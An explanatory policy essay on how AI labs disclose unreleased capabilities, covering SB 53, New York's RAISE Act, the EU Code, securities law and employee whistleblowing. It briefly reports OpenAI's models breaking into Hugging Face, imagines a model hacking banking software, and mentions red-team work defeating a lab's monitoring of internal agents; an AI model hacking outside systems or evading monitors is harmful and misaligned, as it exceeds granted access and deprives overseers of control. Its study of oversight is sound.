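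Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed and can fine companies $1,000 a day for not filing. The list will show which companies are developing frontier models but won't describe what the models can do.

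### The EU Code of Practice

European officials may learn of a model well before it is finished. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching a computing threshold or learning that it will. The threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. But the notice is about the amount of computing, which is only a rough guide to capability.

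The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a detailed way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta declined. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

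A signatory must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy. The framework must estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached so far. This estimate is the closest thing in any of these rules to advance notice of a dangerous capability, and the company can give it as a range of dates or a set of probabilities.

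The company must also send the AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The full report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, and a general account of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The report also covers how more advanced models may differ from the current one, so it can contain news of unreleased models. Companies must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold.

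The Code sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

| Rule | What the lab reports | When | To whom | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
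| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same office, or for the 24-hour report the police or another suitable authority | No, but the state will publish anonymised information each year from 2027 |
| SB 53 | Risk assessments of a new model | By the time outsiders can use it | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| RAISE Act | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Department of Financial Services | No |
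| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same department, or for the 24-hour report the police or another suitable authority | No, but the state will publish anonymised information each year from 2028 |
| RAISE Act | Risk assessments of a new model | By the time outsiders can use it | Everyone | Yes, with redactions |
| EU AI Act | That a model has reached the computing threshold, or will | Two weeks | European Commission | The notice itself is not |
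| EU Code | Safety framework, with forecasts of risk | Five business days after settling it | AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| EU Code | Report on a model | By the time it goes on the market | AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| EU Code | Serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | No |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much these definitions matter. As far as is publicly known, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Under SB 53, OpenAI probably had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the EU Code, it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which OpenAI would have to report within five days.

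Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, but SB 53 didn't oblige the company to tell the public about it because Anthropic has no plans to let outsiders use it. Europe's rules are less clear. They mostly concern models that companies put on the EU market, and lawyers could argue about whether they cover a model used only inside the company that built it.

### Silence and half-truths

US law has no general rule that a company must tell investors anything that would move its share price. In *Basic v. Levinson*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, a manufacturer had falsely denied in public three times that it was discussing a merger. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued once the company announced the deal. The Court held that such false denials can be unlawful. But it also said that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose, and it treated "no comment"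 as a form of silence.

The Court also said that whether an uncertain event is important enough to count as "material" depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be. Suppose a security finding has a 30% chance of delaying a model, and the delay would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $3 billion, which is under 0.2% of the value of a company worth $1.75 trillion but 15% of the value of one worth $20 billion. The Court didn't set a percentage threshold, so a large company's lawyers and its shareholders can reasonably disagree about whether such a finding is material.

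In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Court went further, ruling unanimously that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main rule against securities fraud, for a "pure omission", even if another regulation required the company to speak. The government can still enforce that regulation. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored high-sulphur fuel oil that a new international shipping rule would make much harder to sell, but the company hadn't discussed the rule in its public filings. Its share price fell by about 41% when it reported that customers were renting less storage. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that regulations required companies to describe known trends like this one.

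Investors can sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. The US Supreme Court illustrated the difference between silence and a half-truth by comparing a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. A lab that says nothing about its next model hasn't told a half-truth, but a lab that announces the model is on schedule has, if it knows that a hacking test has just put the release in doubt.

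A warning can also be a half-truth if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered a bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't disclose the bug, and in its next two quarterly reports it told investors that the risks it had described earlier hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, and the company later settled for $350 million. Before a lab warns investors that its models "could" one day attack outside computers, it should check whether one already has.

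Listed companies must publish annual and quarterly reports and promptly announce certain events, such as a change of chief executive, but a new AI capability isn't one of those events. The strictest duty applies when a company first sells shares to the public, because buyers can sue if its registration statement omits a material fact that the rules require. Whether a scientific result, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is material would depend on what it implies about the company's future profits.

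Labs preparing to sell shares have reason to be careful about what they say, since the same capability can be good news for investors and bad news for regulators. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe enough. Investors and regulators can read what a lab tells the other group. If a lab plays down a hacking capability to officials and boasts about it to investors, at least one of the statements is probably misleading.

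### The quiet period and Regulation FD

The quiet period around a share offering has three stages. Before a company files its registration statement, it generally may not offer its shares to the public, and regulators can treat publicity that stirs up interest as an offer. After it files, and until regulators clear the filing, it may make written offers only through its prospectus and a few other approved documents. After a new listing, dealers must supply the prospectus for another 25 days, and companies usually stay cautious until then. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its 25 days run to 14 December, which is when Zvi says its quiet period ends.

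If a company breaks these rules, regulators can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's shares were due to go on sale, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus.

During the quiet period, a company may keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers and suppliers, provided it isn't aimed at investors. A lab that has published monthly security notices for two years is therefore in a much safer position than one that suddenly announces a dramatic capability a week before its listing. The rules also don't prevent a lab from privately warning a software vendor or sending a report to a regulator.

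Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", covers companies that are already public. If a senior official, or someone who regularly deals with investors, gives material news to a broker, a fund manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must also tell the public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it wasn't. The rule doesn't cover news given to people who have agreed to keep it confidential, and ordinary communications with regulators, customers and suppliers mostly fall outside it. So a listed lab can usually warn a regulator or a customer privately about a new capability, but it can't privately tell investors who are free to trade on the news.

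### What researchers have proposed

SB 53 requires regular summaries but specifies little about what they should contain. In their 2026 paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories to fill this gap.

| Category | Examples of what the lab would report | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests related to AI research; sudden improvements in areas such as hacking; the share of internal computing that goes to these models | Rivals could learn the lab's strategy |
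| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days | Rivals could copy the lab's methods, and the public might be alarmed |
| Safety measures | How the lab monitors the models, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitors | Attackers, or the models themselves, could learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Weak procedures would embarrass the lab |

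They recognise that companies may resist answering everything, so they pick out four questions that they think offer a lot of benefit for little cost:

1. What worrying behaviour does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the models the public can use?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to the lab's training process does a human expert review, and how?

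The second question is the one whose answer would reveal a held-back capability. Anthropic partly answered it for Model 2 by publishing comparisons with Mythos 5, though it didn't include hacking among the report's main threats. None of the four questions covers who can use the models; that question appears only in the longer list. Anyone worried about a small group gaining too much power would probably want to include it in the four.

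Charnock and colleagues want a lab to report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They concede that nobody has yet defined a significant change. One approach, which they take from Delaney and colleagues (2026), is to report when something undermines the lab's last published argument that its models are safe. The lab would then write a full report after a large jump in capability. If little had changed in 90 days, a short statement saying so might be enough.

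They also recommend tiered disclosure, in which labs give regulators or trusted evaluators the details and the public a summary. SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only part of this for models in internal use, because officials receive summaries and the public gets no report on them.

In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, an article for *Time*, Kokotajlo and Ball (2024) propose that labs tell the public when they first see a major new capability in a model still in development. Their other proposals concern the goals that labs train into their models, publishing safety cases, and protecting whistleblowers. According to Axios, Ball is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

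Someone would have to decide what counts as a major capability. The simplest test would be whether a model has crossed one of the danger levels that SB 53 already requires large developers to define in their published frameworks. The lab would announce when that happened, as OpenAI did with Astra. A lab could avoid announcements by setting its levels higher, so an outside body would need to review them.

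METR's 2026 review of internal models took a third approach, in which outsiders examined the models and then published a report. The review covered February and March and came out on 19 May. It gave the public an independent account of four companies' internal models, but too late to serve as an early warning. Anthropic had begun using Mythos Preview internally in February, and the model had been public knowledge for six weeks when METR published.

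### The banking case, day by day

Suppose the break-in happens in 2027, when the RAISE Act is in force, and the lab's next quarterly summaries to California and New York are due on day 30. The table shows what the lab would have to report about the two flaws and the model that found them.

| Day | Existing law | Charnock and colleagues | Kokotajlo and Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the model breaks in | No report, but the lab must follow its own framework | No report yet, unless the lab changes how it uses the model | Arguably a public statement already, though the finding is unconfirmed |
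| 7: a researcher confirms it | No report | Details to regulators or trusted evaluators and a short public summary, because the finding undermines earlier assurances | A public statement that a model in development has a major new hacking capability |
| 30: the vendor repairs one flaw | Confidential summaries to both states, if the lab has assessed the risk from internal use | No new report unless the risk or use has changed | Nothing further |
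| 90: the vendor has repaired both | No report until the next summaries, around day 120 | Next regular report due by day 97 | Nothing further |

If the dates fell less conveniently, the state officials could wait about three months to hear about the finding. European officials might already have the lab's forecast of when it would reach a new level of risk, but they wouldn't normally get a full report until the model went on the market. They could hear sooner if the finding cast doubt on the lab's assessment of a similar model already on sale.

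None of these laws or proposals requires the lab to warn the vendor or the banks. The vendor would learn of the flaws if the lab followed a voluntary disclosure policy, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, or if an official passed on the contents of a summary. For the people in most danger, this gap is more serious than any missed deadline for reporting to the state.

On day 7 the lab could announce a major advance in hacking without naming the kind of software involved. This would satisfy Kokotajlo and Ball without endangering the banks. Rivals already know from Mythos Preview that such an advance is possible. A public statement on day 0 would be premature, since three successes in ten attempts might reflect an error in the test setup.

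The lab's duties to investors would depend on what it had already told them. If it had said nothing about the model's release date, it could probably stay silent until its next regular report. If it had promised a spring release and now doubted it could deliver, repeating the promise on day 8 would be a half-truth. A listed lab would be wise to ask the banks for confidentiality when it warned them on day 30, because many banks own brokers and fund managers. Its staff should also avoid trading the vendor's shares, since betting against them before the flaws were public would probably be insider trading.

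### Reports that nobody can check

Charnock and colleagues admit that a lab could satisfy every reporting rule and still understate the danger. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks, and regulators can use that written record if a company's claims later turn out to be false.

This is reassuring only if the truth is likely to come out. A company that expects nobody to look inside its systems has much less to fear from a written record, and the fines are small. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer and former judge, recalls in *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (2026), an article about Mythos Preview, that defendants often told her at sentencing that they had broken the law only once. Sometimes this was true, and sometimes it was only the one time they had been caught. Regulators reading about a model's first known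 misbehaviour likewise may not know whether it was the first or only the first to be detected.

Giving outsiders access is a better answer. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers have done similar work on safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs agreed to all of this voluntarily. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Signatories of the EU Code who don't use an outside evaluator must justify that decision to the AI Office.

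Reporting duties could also lead labs to study their own models less. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish might discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. SB 53 may add to this pressure because it requires a lab to summarise "any assessment" of risk from using its models internally, so a lab that does fewer assessments has less to report. The law limits this by requiring the lab's framework to explain how it assesses such risks, and requiring the lab to follow that framework. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which would make companies more willing to be examined. Reviews would probably be franker as a result, but the public would have to trust that somebody acted on them.

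### A minimum that becomes a maximum

Once there is an official list of what to disclose, companies may refuse to disclose anything else. Charnock and colleagues accept that labs could treat their list as a ceiling, but say they have stressed that it is incomplete and will need updating. That caveat won't restrain a company that wants to do the minimum. They also mention that a lab could justify its own practices by pointing to reports that show rivals have weaker internal governance, though they think most risks of this kind are manageable or unlikely to matter much.

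The evidence so far is mixed on whether companies will disclose more than the law requires. Anthropic disclosed far more about Model 2 than SB 53 required. But California's lawmakers dropped the requirement to publish internal-use assessments, and as far as is publicly known, no lab has volunteered to publish its quarterly summaries. Charnock and colleagues suggest basing public reports on those summaries, with the sensitive passages removed. This would take little extra work, since the companies already have to write the summaries.

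A minimum disclosure requirement is still useful where companies now disclose nothing. Companies would be less likely to treat it as a maximum if lawmakers required answers to broad questions, such as how a lab's internal models differ from its public ones, and let officials update the detailed tests. Charnock and colleagues note that two of the tests they recommend may already be too easy for the strongest models. If a law named those tests, labs' reports would soon be uninformative even when complete.

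### Information useful to rivals

Reports on internal models could help competitors or alarm them into speeding up. Charnock and colleagues take this risk most seriously for the share of computing that a lab devotes to its internal models. If that share suddenly rose, rivals might conclude that the lab had begun to automate its own research, and try to do the same. They propose that labs publish only rough or adjusted figures and give the exact ones to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. Labs could publish information about a model's family after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues consider the added risk of a race minimal with these precautions.

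That is probably right for most of their list. A rival gains little from learning that human experts review 60% of a lab's training changes. It gains more from the answer to the second priority question, which could reveal a sudden improvement in a model's hacking or research ability. For that question, the lab could tell the public which of its published danger levels the model had reached and give regulators the test scores.

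Companies can exaggerate this objection, because the laws already protect their secrets. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a lab remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes. The lab must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full version for five years. Officials are also supposed to protect the confidential summaries from unauthorised access, although a summary of several labs' most dangerous models would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

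These laws don't reach every lab. Forrest points out that other models may already match Mythos Preview, that some may be in China, and that their developers have little reason to tell Americans. American labs could argue that they are being asked to reveal their position to competitors who reveal nothing. That argument supports keeping technical details confidential, but it is a weaker reason not to tell an American regulator that a model can break into banks, especially if the regulator supervises those banks and a foreign model may soon be able to do the same.

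## What employees may say when the company is silent

Reporting laws apply to the company, but its employees learn of a new capability first. If the lab in the banking example told neither the vendor nor the state, its own testers might be the only people who could warn anyone. Their contracts forbid them to discuss much of their work, and the law protects them only in some circumstances.

### Five kinds of staff speech

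An authorised statement has the company's approval, as Pachocki's essay on OpenAI's training figures did. A hint, such as a cryptic joke on social media, suggests something without making a checkable claim. An internal or regulator report goes privately to someone with the power to act, such as a manager, a board member or a government agency. In a leak, an employee gives confidential information to a journalist, usually on condition of anonymity. In a public warning, a current or former employee speaks under their own name.

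| Kind of speech | What the audience can learn | What it risks | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised statement | What the company is prepared to answer for | Leaving out whatever is awkward | Compare it with test results and earlier statements |
| Hint | Almost nothing | Raising or lowering expectations for no good reason | Nobody outside can |
| Internal or regulator report | The details, if the recipient asks for them | Retaliation, or no response | The recipient can demand records and question other staff |
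| Leak | What the company would rather hide | Helping attackers, or giving one side of an internal quarrel | Read the documents, or find independent sources |
| Public warning | Who is worried, and what their job let them see | The speaker's career, and alarm that nobody can act on | Question the speaker, and ask colleagues who disagree |

When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, he warned in a public post that AI models would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything". US senator Marsha Blackburn (2026) quoted him in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* when she urged Congress to act. Readers learned from his prediction that somebody with inside knowledge was worried enough to leave, but not what any particular model could already do.

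### OpenAI's exit agreements

A leak in 2024 was much easier to check, because it included documents. On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she says it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

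Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as conceding that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". Altman's statement and Piper's report can both be true, because the threat of losing vested equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

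On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them, and it didn't say how many there were. Those released could criticise the company but still had to protect its confidential information.

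Until then, the agreement had made it impossible to tell what former employees' silence meant. Outsiders who heard no complaints from people leaving OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that those people had little to complain about, because the agreement was itself secret and there was no reason to suspect that they were staying quiet because of money.

### The Right to Warn letter

Twelve days later, eleven present and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argue that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models that the public doesn't, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. As long as no government oversees the companies effectively, present and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account.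 But confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay or shares.
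2. It will provide a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and will make the anonymity verifiable.
3. It will let staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth is the most controversial because it covers confidential information. The signatories accept that staff should use a company's anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists, and should never release more than they need to.

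Six of the letter's thirteen signatories signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still working at either company. This is some evidence for the letter's claim that staff feared retaliation.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret would help another organisation copy the system. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. In the banking case, the lab's training method is a trade secret, while an email recording the decision not to tell the vendor is confidential but not a trade secret.

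The distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover the most dangerous facts in the example, the two software flaws. They are in somebody else's software and wouldn't help anyone copy the lab's model, but publishing them could help criminals rob banks. A rule about what staff may publish therefore needs an exception for information hazards as well as for trade secrets.

Anonymity is also harder to provide than the second principle suggests. If only four people saw the test, the company can easily guess who reported it. A reporting channel protects people better when many employees know about the problem, or when the person receiving the report can ask the company for a whole class of records without saying why.

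### What the companies have promised since

OpenAI published its internal Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Staff can take a concern to several people in the company or to an anonymous hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises their right to report to government agencies. This meets part of the second principle, though a company hotline is not an independent organisation. The policy does little for staff who want to warn the public.

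In the same month, Anthropic made a promise closer to the first principle. It said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also said that anyone who signed a non-disparagement agreement would be free to disclose that it existed, which addresses the worst feature of OpenAI's old contract.

Outsiders can read these promises but can't see whether staff trust them. A hotline that receives no reports may mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody dares to use it. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose how staff report incidents and how the company responds. If labs also published the number of reports and what became of them, without identifying anyone, readers could tell whether staff used the channels.

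### Reasons to keep a confidence

Companies have good reasons, including security, to restrict what their staff say. An employee who tells a journalist about a model can't control who reads the article, and the news that a powerful model exists may attract thieves. Someone who trains models may not recognise which details would help a hacker.

Employees who are considering a leak also owe something to their colleagues. People investigating a problem need to be able to write "I think we've made a terrible mistake" before they know whether they have. If newspapers publish such messages, staff will stop writing them and the company will be worse at finding its mistakes. A leaker may also expose colleagues who took no part in the decision, and who may lose their jobs or money as a result.

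The third reason is that most employees know only some of the facts. An engineer may see the model break into the banking software but not the message her manager sent to the vendor an hour later. If she then accuses the company of hiding the flaws, she will be wrong, although everything she saw was real.

These are strong arguments against giving a newspaper the details, but much weaker ones against reporting privately to a regulator, which can protect the information and ask the company for the part the employee didn't see.

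The letter's case for speaking has become somewhat weaker since 2024, because officials in California now receive summaries of internal risk assessments. But the company writes those summaries, and if it leaves out the break-in, the engineer who ran the test can notice while an official reading the summary can't. Employees are most useful as witnesses when the company's report is false or incomplete.

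### What SB 53 protects

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a danger or a violation of the law, or use a contract to stop them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

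Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass reports to their directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

That last rule could matter a great deal, because companies rarely admit to retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

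SB 53's whistleblower protections have three large gaps. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues think the broader test in a proposed federal law is arguably better suited to uncertain AI risks. Finally, SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who tells a journalist, the public or the people in danger.

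A covered employee can report that a developer has broken SB 53 without having to show that a catastrophe is likely. This includes reports that the developer has broken a promise in its published framework. So the more specific a developer's published commitments are, the more its safety staff can report with legal protection.

Securities law gives employees another way to report concerns, whether or not they work on safety. A company may not stop anyone from reporting possible securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sometimes pays for such information. An employee who knows that a publicly traded lab has misled investors about a model may have better protection than one who knows only that the model is dangerous.

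### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had protection on these terms for decades, and that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes over these protections into private arbitration.

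The federal AI whistleblower bill would cover present and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues say that only a later version covers contractors. Staff would have six years to bring a claim, but the bill offers no financial reward.

Congress has made little progress on the bill. It went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, and 22 organisations wrote to the chairman in support, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate's July vote to start debating the defence bill was 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed, and the debate still hadn't begun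 by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone*, 2026). Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress begins in January 2027, but its supporters can reintroduce it.

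Another federal law could replace California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Sayidali and colleagues say that the package's original draft had its own whistleblower protections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the package, has since been rewriting the part on frontier models so that it would override only weaker state laws. Whether staff in California gain or lose protection will depend on which version passes.

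### The engineer in the banking case

Suppose an engineer on the lab's security team ran the test that broke into the banking software. On day 0 she has no good reason to go outside the company, because the finding may be a mistake. By day 7 a colleague has confirmed it. The engineer asks whether anyone has told the vendor, and her manager says the company will do so on day 60, after a product launch.

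The table shows how many days each of her options leaves the banks open to attack, using the same invented numbers as before. Repairs take 90 days, and criminals take 20 days to find the flaws after any publicity.

| What the engineer does | Criminals would find the flaws alone on day 120 | Criminals would find them alone on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, and the lab warns the vendor and banks privately on day 60 | 30 days | 110 days |
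| Reports to CISA on day 10, and it warns the vendor and banks by day 14 | 0 days | 64 days |
| Tells a newspaper on day 10 | 70 days | 70 days |

The private report is best in both columns. The leak is better than silence if criminals are close to finding the flaws and worse if they aren't, and the engineer probably doesn't know whether they are. If the lab had told the vendor on day 7, a leak would only do harm.

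SB 53 may protect her report to CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, because CISA is a federal authority. As a tester, she is probably a covered employee. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk, and three successful break-ins on an isolated copy may not be enough. Her case would be stronger if the lab had broken a promise in its published framework. The federal bill would help her more, since an unrepaired flaw in software that many banks use is a fairly specific danger.

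The employee could protect the banks most quickly by writing to the vendor herself, but SB 53 doesn't protect her if she does. An engineer who uses the model only to write code, and who hears about the break-in over lunch, probably isn't covered at all, whoever she tells.

If CISA hasn't acted by day 30 and the vendor still doesn't know, the engineer has a reasonable case for a public warning. Without naming the software or describing the flaws, she could say under her own name that her employer is withholding a serious security finding from the company whose software is affected. This would pressure the lab and give criminals little useful information. She would have followed the order that the Right to Warn signatories recommend, but she could still lose her job.

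### Hints on social media

Neither the argument for speaking nor the argument for confidentiality supports dropping hints, because hints reveal some of what the company wants to protect without giving the public anything it can use.

In September 2023 Altman wrote on Reddit, "AGI has been achieved internally". He then edited the comment to say he was joking. On 4 January 2025 he posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow. Sixteen days later he complained that the hype on the site was "out of control again". He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and asked followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100.

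The denial was informative because it was a plain statement that could embarrass him if it proved false. The advice about expectations wasn't, because his followers' expectations varied widely. Someone who expected AGI in a month and someone who expected a slightly better chatbot could not both have been wrong by a factor of 100.

Altman was only one cause of the excitement. In December OpenAI had announced impressive test results for a new model, o3, and other people were spreading rumours. But followers who had seen Altman joke about secret breakthroughs had some excuse for taking the rumours seriously.

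A hint from a lab's staff can change what people believe even when it carries no information. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that the lab has made a secret breakthrough, and that its staff are three times as likely to post cryptic jokes if it has. After seeing a joke, they should raise their estimate to 25%. But if staff joke just as often when nothing has happened, the right estimate is still 10%. The readers have reasoned correctly from a false assumption about how the staff behave, and they have no way to discover that it is false.

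The readers who can understand an employee's hint about a new capability are usually competitors rather than the people who need to prepare for it. A researcher at a rival lab may know what the employee works on and who recently joined the team, and can make a good guess at what the hint refers to. A bank's security manager can't make that guess, so if the hint is about hacking, the rival may start a new project while the bank does nothing.

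Hints also let the speaker avoid responsibility, because a post that seemed to predict a breakthrough can be called a joke if none follows. That excuse may work less well at a publicly traded company. In 2018 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, posted that he was considering buying out Tesla's other shareholders and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for misleading investors. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, and the company agreed to oversee his posts about its business.

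None of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appears to have published rules on what staff may post about unreleased models. They may well have internal rules, but outsiders can't tell whether a cryptic post breaks them, follows them or has the company's approval. A short public rule would help. It would let staff mention an unreleased model only with the company's permission, and only to say something readers could eventually check. The rule would need an exception for warnings about risk, or the company could use it to silence people who sign letters like the one in 2024.

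## Staff communications in a crisis

Rumours about an unreleased model matter most when something has just gone wrong at the company that built it. In the first hours after a break-in or the dismissal of a chief executive, few people know what happened, and those who do are often too busy to explain or have been told not to by lawyers. Executives still write to staff, and staff still post on social media and ring journalists, even if they don't know what happened. A message meant for one audience may reach all the others by evening.

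An unannounced capability adds to the confusion because it can seem to explain almost anything. If the chief executive leaves, people can speculate that he hid a breakthrough from the board or that a breakthrough frightened the board. They can explain a researcher's resignation or a delayed product in the same way. Outsiders can't test these stories because they don't know what the lab's unreleased models can do. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a well-documented example, because many of the people involved later testified about it under oath.

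### OpenAI, 16–22 November 2023

On Thursday 16 November, Sam Altman told a summit of world leaders in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the past couple of weeks. He didn't say what the company had discovered. The same day, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing him. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

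The board announced Altman's removal as chief executive on Friday. In two sentences of the statement, OpenAI (2023) explained that a review had found he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the directors had lost confidence in him. The statement gave no example of anything he had concealed. More of it was about the qualifications of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive.

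On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to staff about Sam Altman's dismissal. According to Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023), he attributed it to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board and ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Reporters had seen the memo by the end of the day.

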